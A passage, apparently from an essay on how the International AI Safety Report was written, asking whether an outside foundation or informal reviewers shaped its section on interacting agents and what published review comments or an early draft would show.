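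Neither the Foundation nor the Report's writers seem to have said publicly that the Foundation advised on the Report's coverage of interacting agents. The Foundation may still have given advice. Reviewers of a government-backed report may prefer not to publicize their comments, and an informal reviewer may have sent only a few lines by email.

The published process does not settle the question either. Bengio and colleagues say that the writers consider feedback and incorporate it where appropriate, but the writers do not publish the comments or their replies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the models for the series, publishes reviewers' comments on its assessment reports together with the authors' responses. A similar archive for the International AI Safety Report would show whether anyone objected to the reliability label and how the writers responded.

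An early draft of section 2.2.1 would also help. If the three terms appeared only after a reviewer's comment, the case for influence through review would be strong. If the draft already contained them before any outside specialist had read it, the four informal reviewers were not their source. That draft would still not separate the effect of the published taxonomy from that of Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote it and was on the report's writing team.
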